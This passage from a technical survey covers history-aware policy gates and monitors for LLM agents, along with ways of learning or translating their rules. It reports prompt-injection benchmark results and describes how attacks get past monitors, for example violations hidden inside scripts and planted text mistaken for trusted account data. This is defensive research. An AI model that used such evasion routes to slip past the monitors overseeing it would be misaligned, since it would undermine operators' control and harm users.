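Applying these conditions to the twelve test rules gives the following results.

| Rule | In the fragment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | Yes | A fixed number of states is enough |
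| R4 | Only with fixed periods | A sliding window depends on the order of times |
| R5 | Yes | One rising counter for each recipient and day |
| R6 | No | The counter falls, or the rule compares two counters |
| R7 | Yes | One flag for each account, if each event names one returned account |
| R8 | No | Copying a file involves two keys |
| R9 | Only with a depth limit | Otherwise the monitor has to relate each sub-agent to its caller |
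| R10 | No | It isn't a safety property |
| R11 | Yes, given the judge's answer | It needs no history |
| R12 | Yes | One rising counter for each day, if the trace covers all sessions |

For R5 and R12, a trusted clock has to attach the day to each event.

The ban on mixing components excludes some natural rules. For example, "at most $5,000 per recipient, unless the user has switched to business mode" combines a counter for each recipient with a global flag. If the user instead approves a higher limit for one recipient at a time, the flag can be part of that recipient's state, and the rule is no longer excluded.

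A rule outside the fragment may still be easy to analyse. R6, for example, has a single counter, and a run that starts with a refund violates the rule. The fragment matters most to designers of policy languages, because they have to build a tool that works for every rule a user might write.

### What Dogwood gives up

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so an analysis tool only has to consider single requests. According to AWS, its Cedar Analysis toolkit can answer questions such as whether two policies are equivalent, whether a change grants unintended permissions, whether policies conflict, and whether a new policy could accidentally deny all access. Suppose a shop permits refunds of up to $100, and someone adds a policy that permits refunds of up to $500 to gift cards. The tool considers every possible request, including those a test suite might miss, so it can determine whether the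 new rules allow any request that the old ones denied, such as a $200 refund to a gift card.

According to InfoQ, a policy set that uses Dogwood's temporal conditions can no longer be analysed formally, which is why the team built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. In a typical coding project, three or four temporal rules could therefore prevent formal analysis of the whole set of about 21 rules.

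This is partly a limitation of the tools rather than the rules. Dogwood's version of R2 describes a two-state automaton, and programs have been able to analyse such automata for decades. A tool could recognise the simple temporal conditions and translate them into automata or Ray's fragment.

Operators can also do some analysis by removing the temporal conditions in a way that can only make the rule set more permissive. Whatever Cedar Analysis then proves impossible, such as a push to the main branch, is also impossible under the full set. If temporal conditions appear only in "forbid" policies, the operator can delete those policies and analyse the rest, because a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". If a "permit" has a temporal condition, the operator can drop the condition and keep the policy. For example, AWS gives a policy that permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked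 up within the last hour. For the analysis, the operator can treat this policy as permitting every transfer.

This method can't show that useful actions remain possible. For example, if a policy requires an approval that arrives only in a chat window, Dogwood never records the approval and blocks every transfer, and the simplified rules would not reveal this. AWS offers a mode that only logs a temporal policy's decisions, which operators can use to look for such mistakes. This tests the policy on real runs, but only on those that have already happened.

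A language for rules about history can still support other checks. BPFence, for example, distinguishes events the kernel can block from those it can only observe. Its compiler rejects a policy that specifies blocking an observe-only event, so the policy's author finds the problem before deployment.

### Proofs in Lean

A proof can provide guarantees where no general algorithm exists. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate whose policies are Lean programs. A policy can use "previously", "once" and "since", with time limits, and can apply them to the events of one user, conversation or resource. The gate allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

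- At least one "permit" applies.
- Every requirement that applies is satisfied.
- No "forbid" applies.
- The evaluation runs without errors, such as missing data.

The main theorem states that, for every policy and history, the program that makes these decisions allows a call exactly when the policy's logical definition allows it. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the gate constructs no proofs while the agent runs. A policy's author can also prove theorems about particular rules. For one set of policies, Sankar and colleagues proved that every allowed call has a valid grant for each of its effects, and an unused confirmation if it needs approval. Cedar Analysis checks such properties automatically, while in Lean someone has to state the theorem and prove it.

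The experiments used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark used for Agent-C, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. Seventeen of these broke a rule about earlier events. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, which follows from how the gate works.

| Version | Tasks completed |
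|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% |
| LeanGuard, with a bare refusal | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

The loss with bare refusals is statistically significant, but the loss with hints is not.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of instructions hidden in data from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had no permission to change anything, and their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they seldom require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's messages to the user, which LeanGuard doesn't check.

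Lean can also search for a corrected version of a blocked call and prove that the policy allows it. For example, it may change a refund so that the money goes back to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 calls that were blocked because of their arguments, and Lean found a provably allowed correction for 88 of them. The median search took 2 milliseconds. They ran the searches after the tasks had finished, so the agents didn't receive the corrections.

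The policies took considerable work to write. For τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues needed 583 lines of Lean for 45 rules covering 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. For DTap, they needed 199 reviewed contracts, each describing what one tool does and which data it affects. Where a contract couldn't determine a call's effect, LeanGuard blocked the call. It blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands, which coding agents use constantly.

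The proofs don't show that a policy matches what its author wanted. They rely on the software around the gate to report the state of the outside world correctly and to send every important call through the gate.

### Run time or lost analysis

For most agents, losing the ability to analyze rules matters more than the extra run time. Suppose each step takes the model 5 seconds and a tool 1 second. If the monitor slows the tool by 8.4%, the highest figure for ActPlane, it adds 84 milliseconds to the 6-second step, or 1.4%. Remembering history adds even less, because much of that overhead comes from simply intercepting events.

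A badly chosen rule can do far more harm. In LeanGuard's medical tasks, the gate refused to let agents register patients, and nearly every later step depended on registration. Success on harmless tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. The gate was enforcing its policy correctly, so neither a faster monitor nor the proof of the decision program would have helped. Checking whether the policy ever allowed a patient to be registered would have revealed the problem before the first run. This is similar to AWS's question about whether a policy accidentally denies all access.

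Analysis can't catch every mistake. If an author writes $50,000 instead of $5,000, the rule can still fire and doesn't conflict with any other rule. A containment check would reveal the error only if the author compared the rule with an earlier version or a separate upper limit.

Run time matters more when many agents share one gate. If 1,000 agents each make a call every five seconds, the gate receives 200 calls per second. Under a shared limit such as R12, the gate must check and update the total one call at a time, which leaves 5 milliseconds per call. A counter easily finishes in that time, but an engine that rereads a day's log for every call would not.

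Operators can often avoid the choice by stating a rule in a simpler form. R4 with fixed five-minute periods is in Ray's fragment, while the sliding version is not. The fixed version allows short bursts above the limit, but an operator who accepts them gets a rule that takes few resources to enforce and that a program can analyse.

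## What does a richer rule language cost when rules are learned or generated?

Writing formal rules by hand is slow, as it was for LeanGuard's policies. An operator could instead use a program to infer rules from records of past runs, or a language model to translate them from plain language. A richer rule language makes both harder, because more candidate rules fit the same examples and fewer automatic checks can tell the candidates apart.

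### Why logs of safe runs don't reveal a limit

Suppose a company has logs of an agent's runs, all of which complied with an unwritten limit on transfers. The runs contain one, two or three transfers. These logs are consistent with a limit of three, four or 100, or with no limit. Another compliant run with seven transfers would rule out only the limits below seven.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this problem is general. In his model, a learner receives allowed sequences one at a time, in any order, and every allowed sequence eventually appears. The learner guesses a rule after each sequence, and succeeds if its guess is eventually correct and never changes again. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) explains that no learner can succeed this way for the class of regular languages, or for any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

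The proof idea is easy to follow for transfers. Take a learner that can identify every possible limit, and feed it logs as follows:

1. Supply runs with at most one transfer until the learner guesses a limit of one. It must do so eventually, because one may be the true limit.
2. Add runs with two transfers until it guesses two.
3. Continue in the same way with three, four and so on.

If there is no limit, the learner keeps changing its guess forever, even though these logs eventually include every allowed run. A learner that correctly identifies every limit therefore fails when there is no limit.

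A program can avoid the problem by assuming that a limit exists and choosing the lowest one that fits the logs. In the example, it would set the limit at three, and the gate would block the first legitimate run with four transfers.

A learner that also receives labelled examples of forbidden runs can identify any regular, context-free or context-sensitive language in Gold's sense. If a rule caps the number of transfers, one allowed run with three and one forbidden run with four are enough to show that the cap is three. For safety properties, each label also applies to many other traces, since every beginning of an allowed run is allowed and every continuation of a forbidden run is forbidden. But most logs contain few violations. A gate's denials are labelled examples too, but learning from them only recovers the rules that the gate already has.

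### The smallest rule that fits the examples

With labelled examples, a natural choice is the smallest automaton that classifies them all correctly. Suppose a company has three examples of how it handles approvals:

- "approve, transfer" is allowed.
- "transfer" is forbidden.
- "approve, transfer, transfer" is forbidden.

An automaton for these examples needs three states: "no approval", "approval ready" and "rule broken". Three automata of this size fit the examples, so choosing the smallest doesn't settle which rule the company wants. They differ in what happens when a second approval arrives while the first is unused, which the examples don't show. In one, the second approval changes nothing, as in R3. In another, it cancels the first. In the third, two approvals in a row break the rule.

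Finding a smallest automaton that fits a set of examples can also take a very long time. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether an automaton with n states fits a given set is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every set unless P equals NP. Trying every automaton quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. By a formula that Fisman cites, there are about 780 million automata with five states and three types of event, and about 5 × 10²³ with ten states.

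Programs still solve many practical cases. One method creates a variable for the state reached after each beginning of each example, then gives a solver two kinds of constraint. Two beginnings that lead to the same state must also lead to the same state after the same next event, and an allowed example can't end in the same state as a forbidden one. Another method, RPNI, builds a tree of the allowed examples and merges its states one pair at a time, undoing any merge that would make the automaton accept a forbidden example. RPNI runs in polynomial time, but its automaton may not be the smallest.

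### Learning R3 by asking questions

A learner that can ask questions needs far fewer examples. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, from 1987, puts two kinds of question to a "teacher", which can be a person or a program:

- **Membership query:** is this trace allowed?
- **Equivalence query:** is this automaton the correct rule? If not, the teacher must give a trace that it classifies wrongly.

According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, a learner can never identify an unknown regular language from membership queries alone, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. With equivalence queries alone, the learner could eventually succeed by proposing every automaton in turn, but no algorithm that uses only these queries can be efficient in general.

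L* builds its states with the Myhill–Nerode test, giving two histories different states when it finds a continuation that separates them. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* gives a simple version of the algorithm, which learns R3 as follows:

1. The learner asks about the empty history, a single approval and a single transfer. Only the transfer is forbidden, so it creates one state for allowed histories and one for "rule broken".
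2. It proposes an automaton that forbids every transfer. The teacher rejects this and gives the counterexample "approve, transfer".
3. A transfer is allowed after "approve" but not after the empty history, so the learner gives "approve" its own state. From now on, it also checks what happens if a transfer follows each history.
4. It fills in the table below and proposes the resulting automaton, which the teacher accepts.

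| History | Allowed? | Allowed if a transfer follows? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events | Yes | No | No approval |
| approve | Yes | Yes | Approval ready |
| transfer | No | No | Rule broken |
| approve, approve | Yes | Yes | Approval ready |
| approve, transfer | Yes | No | No approval |

The learner needs two equivalence queries and the verdicts on 11 traces. Four of those traces continue after a forbidden transfer, so a learner restricted to safety properties can skip them.

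The last equivalence query matters most. If the company wanted approvals to accumulate, all 11 verdicts would be the same, and the learner would propose the same automaton. The teacher would then have to notice that this automaton wrongly forbids "approve, approve, transfer, transfer". A manager who knows how approvals should work can easily say whether a given trace should be allowed, but may overlook this case when reading an automaton.

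If a hook already enforces the rule, it can serve as the teacher, and the learner can run it on each trace to answer membership queries. Fisman notes that a large number of membership queries can also replace an equivalence query, though the answer is then no longer certain. If an automaton agrees with the hook on 300 random traces, one can be about 95% confident that the automaton disagrees with the hook on less than 1% of traces from the same source. But the test may never include two approvals in a row, and an attacker could exploit an error in that case.

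The number of questions depends on the number of states, unlike a monitor's storage, which depends on its logarithm. With m states, |Σ| types of event and counterexamples of at most n events, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and about

m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n

membership queries. For a limit of 100 emails per session, m is 102, and the first term alone is 20,808. A person can't answer that many questions. If the learner already knows that the rule is a limit between 0 and 1,023, it can find the number with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time.

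L* needs far more queries to learn a whole rule set at once than to learn each rule separately. A gate can run 20 two-state automata side by side with 20 bits, but L* would learn them as one automaton with up to about a million states, and the bound on its queries would exceed a trillion. Learning the rules separately requires a teacher who can tell which rule a trace breaks.

### Learning rules with counters, stacks or data

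L* never finishes on R6, because the rule has infinitely many groups of histories. Suppose the learner's current automaton counts unrefunded payments only up to ten. The teacher can answer with a counterexample of 11 payments followed by 11 refunds, which the automaton wrongly forbids. The learner then adds a state, and the teacher can answer with 12 payments followed by 12 refunds.

A learner can use queries to learn many rules that need a stack, if the events show when to push and pop. In 2006 Viraj Kumar, P. Madhusudan and Mahesh Viswanathan extended query learning to a class of visibly pushdown automata. For R9, the learner can identify finished sub-agent runs by their marked starts and finishes, then compare two runs by inserting each into the same surrounding trace. If swapping them doesn't change the verdict in any surrounding trace, they belong to the same group. R6 has the same form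 if each payment pushes an item and each refund pops one.

With data values, the learner also has to find out which comparisons matter. Suppose the user has approved the deletion of report.txt and then of budget.txt. To test what the agent may delete next, the learner needs three queries, one for each approved file and one for any other file. If the test contains two deletions, there are ten combinations, because when the first file is not an approved one, the second can also be that same file. With five deletions there are 674. Learning methods for register automata therefore use an additional kind of query, which returns all the relevant comparisons for a given history and type of continuation. Answering it may still take many membership queries.

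These methods suit the rule that the agent may delete only the file named in the latest approval, because that rule needs one register. They don't suit R7, which no fixed number of registers can express. A learner that produces only register automata would keep adding registers for R7, just as L* keeps adding states for R6. A learner for R7 has to be able to use sets from the start.

General context-free rules are the hardest to learn. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives efficient methods for learning the regular languages and restricted classes of context-free languages. In 1991 Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed that no efficient algorithm can learn all context-free grammars, even with membership queries, if certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are hard. A program also can't always answer equivalence queries, because no algorithm can decide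 for every pair of context-free grammars whether they describe the same language.

### Neural networks that track counts and nesting

A neural network could learn to recognise violations without producing an explicit rule. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained small networks on tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, then tested them on longer sequences. LSTMs, which read a sequence step by step and update a memory, learned regular tasks and simple counting. Transformers, which underlie most language models, did not generalise reliably even on some regular tasks. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on tasks that required one. In 2025 Alexandra Butoi and colleagues trained networks directly to judge whether a sequence belongs to a language, and again found that LSTMs often did better than transformers.

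These experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so they provide little evidence about current language models, which can also write and run a program that counts. They do show that good results on short traces may not carry over to longer ones. A gate can avoid this risk for R6, because a few lines of code can keep an exact count. A trained network is more useful for R11, where nobody can write down the exact condition.

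### When a translated rule compiles but means something else

Most operators already have rules in plain language, so the more common task is translation. Zheng and colleagues had a Codex agent with GPT-5.5 translate the 607 rules about actions from their instruction files into ActPlane's language. The agent read each rule, its repository and a description of the language, and could try once more if the compiler found a syntax error. All 607 translations compiled, and only two needed the second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost about 3 cents per rule, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer.

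A compiler checks only that a rule is well formed. If the model translates the rule about running tests before a commit but leaves out the condition about later edits, the rule still compiles and allows "test, edit, commit". Two language model agents reviewed all the translations for errors like this, and people reviewed 100 of them. Zheng and colleagues don't report an error rate from this review.

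Another of their experiments better shows how accurate such translations are. Claude Opus 4.6 translated 38 of the rules without seeing the test runs, which included 114 violations and 76 harmless runs. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. It also wrongly interfered with 18 harmless runs (24%), 17 of them because the translated rule was too broad. Error rates may be lower in ordinary use, because the test runs were deliberately difficult: some violations were hidden in scripts, and some harmless runs closely resembled violations.

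ActPlane failed to secure compliance in 28 of the violating runs. Zheng and colleagues gave the model evidence from each of these runs and let it revise the rule once, after which 26 of the 28 had the correct outcome. But they reran only those 28, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules catch other violations or block harmless runs more often.

### From a policy document to Dogwood

AWS offers a similar service for Dogwood. In *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Amazon describes its four steps:

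1. A language model splits the document into separate rules.
2. It sets aside those that Dogwood can't enforce.
3. It translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools and their fields.
4. The Dogwood compiler checks each policy. If it finds an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The second step prevents a particularly misleading mistake, in which the model turns an unenforceable rule into a valid policy for something else. One of Amazon's examples is a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions, which has the same form as R12. A policy that counted the transfers in each session separately would compile, but a customer with three sessions could make 30 a day. The service instead returns the rule labelled as untranslatable. It does the same with "act in the customer's best financial interest", which sets no condition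 on any action, and with a ban on wire transfers at weekends, because Dogwood has no function for the day of the week.

Amazon warns that a valid policy may still not say what its author meant, and gives no accuracy figures. It advises authors to specify details that people often leave out:

- whether a limit counts attempts or completed actions
- the length of the time window
- whether the limit applies to each caller or to each account
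- whether "three" is still allowed or already too many

Even one of Amazon's own examples may be mistranslated. The rule allows an agent at most three refund attempts on the same account within an hour. The generated policy counts "request" events, which Amazon says include denied refunds. But according to AWS's guide to temporal policies, the engine records a request event only when it authorises a call. Suppose the agent tries two refunds and another policy blocks both for being too large. The written rule leaves the agent one more attempt, but if the guide is right, the generated policy still allows three.

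The correct translation can also depend on the other policies. Amazon's service translates "do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" into a policy that permits transfers after verification. This works if no other policy permits transfers. If another policy permits all transfers under $100, the agent can make those transfers without verification. A "forbid" policy with an exception for verified callers would prevent this.

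A program can check ordinary Cedar policies for some of these mistakes. AWS describes a process in which a language model writes a Cedar policy and Cedar Analysis then checks it with mathematical reasoning. That analysis doesn't cover Dogwood's temporal conditions, so the compiler and a human reader have to catch errors in them.

For finite-state rules, a tool could make the reader's work easier by having two models translate a rule separately, then searching for the shortest trace on which the translations disagree. For the rule about tests, it might show the author the question "May the agent commit after it tests and then edits?", which the author could answer without reading any code. The answer would settle only that difference between the translations, so any mistake they share would remain. For rules in full MFOTL, no algorithm can find such a trace in every case.

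### Rules generated from an agent's failures

A model can also propose rules after something goes wrong. A failed run is an example of what the rules should forbid, but it doesn't show which step was the mistake. If an agent reads .env, runs the tests and then sends an email that leaks a password, a rule against sending email after running tests would have prevented the leak, and so would a rule against sending email after reading .env.

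In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) studied this problem in text-based games. Two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, played eight kinds of game. For each kind, each model read three of its own runs and wrote two rules for later games, one from short summaries of the runs and one from detailed records. This produced 32 rules of at most 80 words each.

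| Quality of the rule | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Sound, with a clear condition and action | 7 |
| Plausible but too general to guide a decision | 9 |
| Tied to a detail of one game, such as a particular room | 5 |
| Wrong about the goal or about cause and effect | 9 |
| Contradictory or impossible to follow | 2 |

Thirty of the 32 rules were well formed, but only seven were sound. Four of the sound rules came from detailed records and three from summaries, so the extra detail hardly helped. Rules written by people raised the models' success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could follow good advice. In a separate experiment, Ray and Goyal tested each new rule on eight games before deciding whether to keep it. One rule that passed this test later reduced successes from 5 in 20 games to 1.

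The results may not apply directly to safety rules, because the rules studied were advice on winning a game, one person classified them, and the models were much weaker than current ones. But a safety team would have the same difficulty deciding how far to extend a lesson from one incident.

### Predicting violations from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns how an agent tends to behave, while people still write the rule. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A gate can't prevent this violation at the last moment because it can't stop time from passing. ProbGuard estimates the risk earlier, while the robot can still return in time.

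Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where n_ij is the number of observed moves from i to j, n_i is the number of all observed moves from i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet. If the robot has left a state ten times, never for the dangerous one, and four states can follow, the estimated risk is 1/14, or about 7%.

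ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the rest of the run will be safe. If the chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, using 30 past runs for each task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
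|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings kept most of the completed tasks, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping at the same threshold.

The monitor also predicted traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator. In one scenario, it warned of a collision 12.6 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.3 and 38.7 seconds ahead at 0.7. The longer warning is of little practical use because, in a separate test, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run at 0.7 and on none at 0.3.

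Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even that guarantee assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it.

The experts therefore have to build any necessary memory into the states. For a traffic rule that requires a car to start within 100 time steps of a green light, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a 103-state automaton that counts down the steps. Under R3, if the chosen facts are only "an approval has occurred" and "a transfer has occurred", ProbGuard has the same limitation as a shallow-history automaton. Its risk estimate can't depend on whether the latest approval is still unused, however many runs it learns from.

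## Do rules that use history stop more attacks?

A gate without memory can stop every fraudulent transfer by blocking all transfers, but then the agent can't pay any bills. Rules that use history should therefore be judged by whether they stop more attacks for the same loss of useful work. Several studies from 2026 measure both attacks stopped and useful work lost, but most of them compare whole systems that also differ in what they observe or how specific their rules are.

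### A policy for one refund

Sapien, the rule engine from the first section, creates a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation. It reads no emails or web pages, so an attacker's text can't influence this first policy. Tiffany and colleagues write policies as regular expressions over tool calls, with three additions:

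- **Stored results.** A policy can save the result of one call and compare later arguments with it.
- **Deferred parts.** If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the policy first allows only fetching the list. Sapien generates the rest once the list has arrived.
- **Semantic checks.** A policy can put a narrow yes-or-no question to a language model, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document.

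A policy in this notation for "refund the person who sent me money last week" might look like this, with invented names for the two checks.

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount    = PREDICATE(amount_from_last_week))
```

The dot means "followed by", and @history stores the list of transactions. The two checks are short Python functions that search this list. Suppose Ann sent the user $20 last week, and nobody else sent anything.

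| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send $20 to Ann | Deny | The agent has not listed the transactions |
| List transactions | Allow | |
| Send $20 to Mallory | Deny | Mallory sent nothing last week |
| Send $20 to Ann | Allow | |
| Send $20 to Ann | Deny | The policy allows only one transfer |

Each check receives only its own argument, so this version doesn't ensure that the amount belongs to the sender. As an earlier section showed, that requires storing senders and amounts as pairs.

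### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

Most security tests plant malicious text and count how often the agent obeys it, so the result depends on both the model's resistance and the gate. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker already controls the agent, and ask whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assume that every semantic check returns the answer the attacker wants, and that a deferred part of the policy allows everything if the attacker could have written the text it is based on.

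An attack failed if the policy forbade a tool it needed. It succeeded if the policy allowed the benchmark's own attack sequence, or if another language model found a sequence that worked. People judged the remaining cases.

The researchers compared rules that use history with an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a language model also generated for each task. They used 949 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, and 212 attacks on Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The table shows the share of attacks that each policy ruled out.

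| Test | Model | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks per model | All four models | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

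The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because most of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote some that use the tools each task needs. An allowlist usually has to permit these tools, so the larger gap on Toolathlon partly reflects the choice of attacks.

Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. The average Toolathlon task also took longer, 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because generating the policy took time.

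A more precise policy can also permit useful calls that a coarse one forbids. In one AgentDojo task, a to-do list included a request for a reply by email. The allowlist left out the email tool to prevent leaks, so the task failed. Sapien deferred the decision until the agent had read the list, then allowed an email only to the list's sender.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from history. The allowlist can't check arguments at all, while some of Sapien's conditions need no memory. For example, a stateless rule for "pay my Acme invoice" can require the vendor to be Acme. Sapien's policy generator also had a second attempt to correct its draft, which the allowlist's generator did not. A fairer baseline would check arguments and get the same second attempt, but would not use stored results or the order of calls.

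More memory would not stop most of the remaining attacks. About 82% of those on AgentDojo and 84% of those on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, as R11 does, or on instructions that the user had delegated to an untrusted source.

### Replaying recorded attacks through MonPoly

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules without running any agents. They fed recorded runs to MonPoly, the monitor for temporal logic with data values. Their five general rules each require an earlier approval for one type of action:

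- deleting or cancelling something
- disabling a protection
- moving money
- sending or sharing data
- changing a setting or operating a device

The first rule, for example, is

always, for all a: destructive(a) → once approved(a).

On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, an older model, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). The rules fired in 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC (71.8%), a collection of attacks in which each call looks harmless until the last one. But they also fired in 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which is far too many for a gate.

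The formulas refer to history, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, because the user gives one instruction at the start of each run and never speaks again. "Once approved(a)" is therefore always false, and the first rule reduces to "never delete or cancel anything". A list of forbidden action types would give the same results. On the banking tasks, where transfers are part of the job, the five rules together flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs.

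Rules that match data values did better. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the lookup returned. In an attack, the agent calls the same three tools in the same order, but the account number appears only in an email. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data, and a similar rule for email addresses.

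| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any sending or sharing of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The monitor caught slightly fewer attacks here when it used history, but the transfer rule flagged only about half as many harmless runs. The harmless samples are small, with 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models in the AgentDojo recordings, matching values cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs and 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs.

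This study comes closest to isolating the effect of the rule language, because it changes only the rule and keeps the same runs and monitor. However, the changed rule also uses new information, the recipient. The study tests only whether a rule fires on recorded runs, and a live agent might find another way to complete its task after the gate blocks a call.

The recorded data also has to be trustworthy. An attacker can plant text that the monitor mistakes for account data, which makes the attacker's account look familiar. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this in the case they tested by accepting a value only from the response to a lookup the agent had made. This restriction did not reduce the number of attacks the rule detected or add false alarms.

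### Twelve fields for a useful recording

None of the attack collections in the study contains real timestamps, so they can't test R4 either. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated time limits on logs they wrote themselves. This shows that MonPoly handles such rules correctly, but not that the rules stop attacks.

They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

- the time, the session and the actor
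- the tool, the type of action, the object and the recipient
- the source of the data and whether that source is trusted
- the identifier of any approval
- the state before and after the action

R2 and R3 need the approval, R4 needs the time, and R7 needs the recipient and the source. R5 needs an amount and R9 needs the agent that started the current agent, but the list has no separate field for either.

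The fields aren't enough if the user never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, the agent must ask before it changes a booking or an order. The user gave permission before such a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, but before the harmful step in 0.6% of the STAC attacks. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, though, so we can't use it to test whether a rule about approvals would stop attacks.

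### Seeing what a script does

ActPlane, the policy engine inside the operating system, combines rules that use history with a better view of what the agent does. Zheng and colleagues compared it with other systems on the 190 test runs from the previous section. They counted a result as correct if the agent complied after a violation, or if a harmless run finished without wrongful interference.

| System | What it observes | Tracks the flow of data? | Correct results |
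|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that checks each call | Tool calls | No | 48.4% |
| Text patterns for forbidden calls | Tool calls | No | 45.3% |
| FIDES, an earlier system with information-flow labels | Tool calls | Yes | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operating system events | Yes | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | Operating system events | Yes | 75.8% |

A gate that never intervened would score about 40%, because about 40% of the runs were harmless. FIDES tracks the flow of data but scored about the same as the language model that checks one call at a time. The systems that observe only tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but did worse when the violation happened inside a script. They detected 34% to 40% of all violations, while ActPlane detected about 75% even without explanations.

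The rest of ActPlane's lead comes from telling the agent what went wrong. The agent went on to comply after 31% of detected violations when it received only a denial, and after 98% when it received a message such as "run the tests first". These comparisons mainly measure the effects of observation and feedback. To measure the effect of the rule language separately, Zheng and colleagues would have to run ActPlane with the same events and messages but without labels or conditions on earlier events. They report a wider lead on the 18 of 38 rules that depend on more than one event.

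A second test ran ActPlane on 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace requests with unsafe side effects, such as leaking passwords. Without ActPlane, 106 runs ended unsafely, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. A language model wrote separate rules for each task from the task's description, and a rule that forbids writing to one named file needs no history. The test didn't compare ActPlane with a stateless version, so it provides little evidence about the value of memory.

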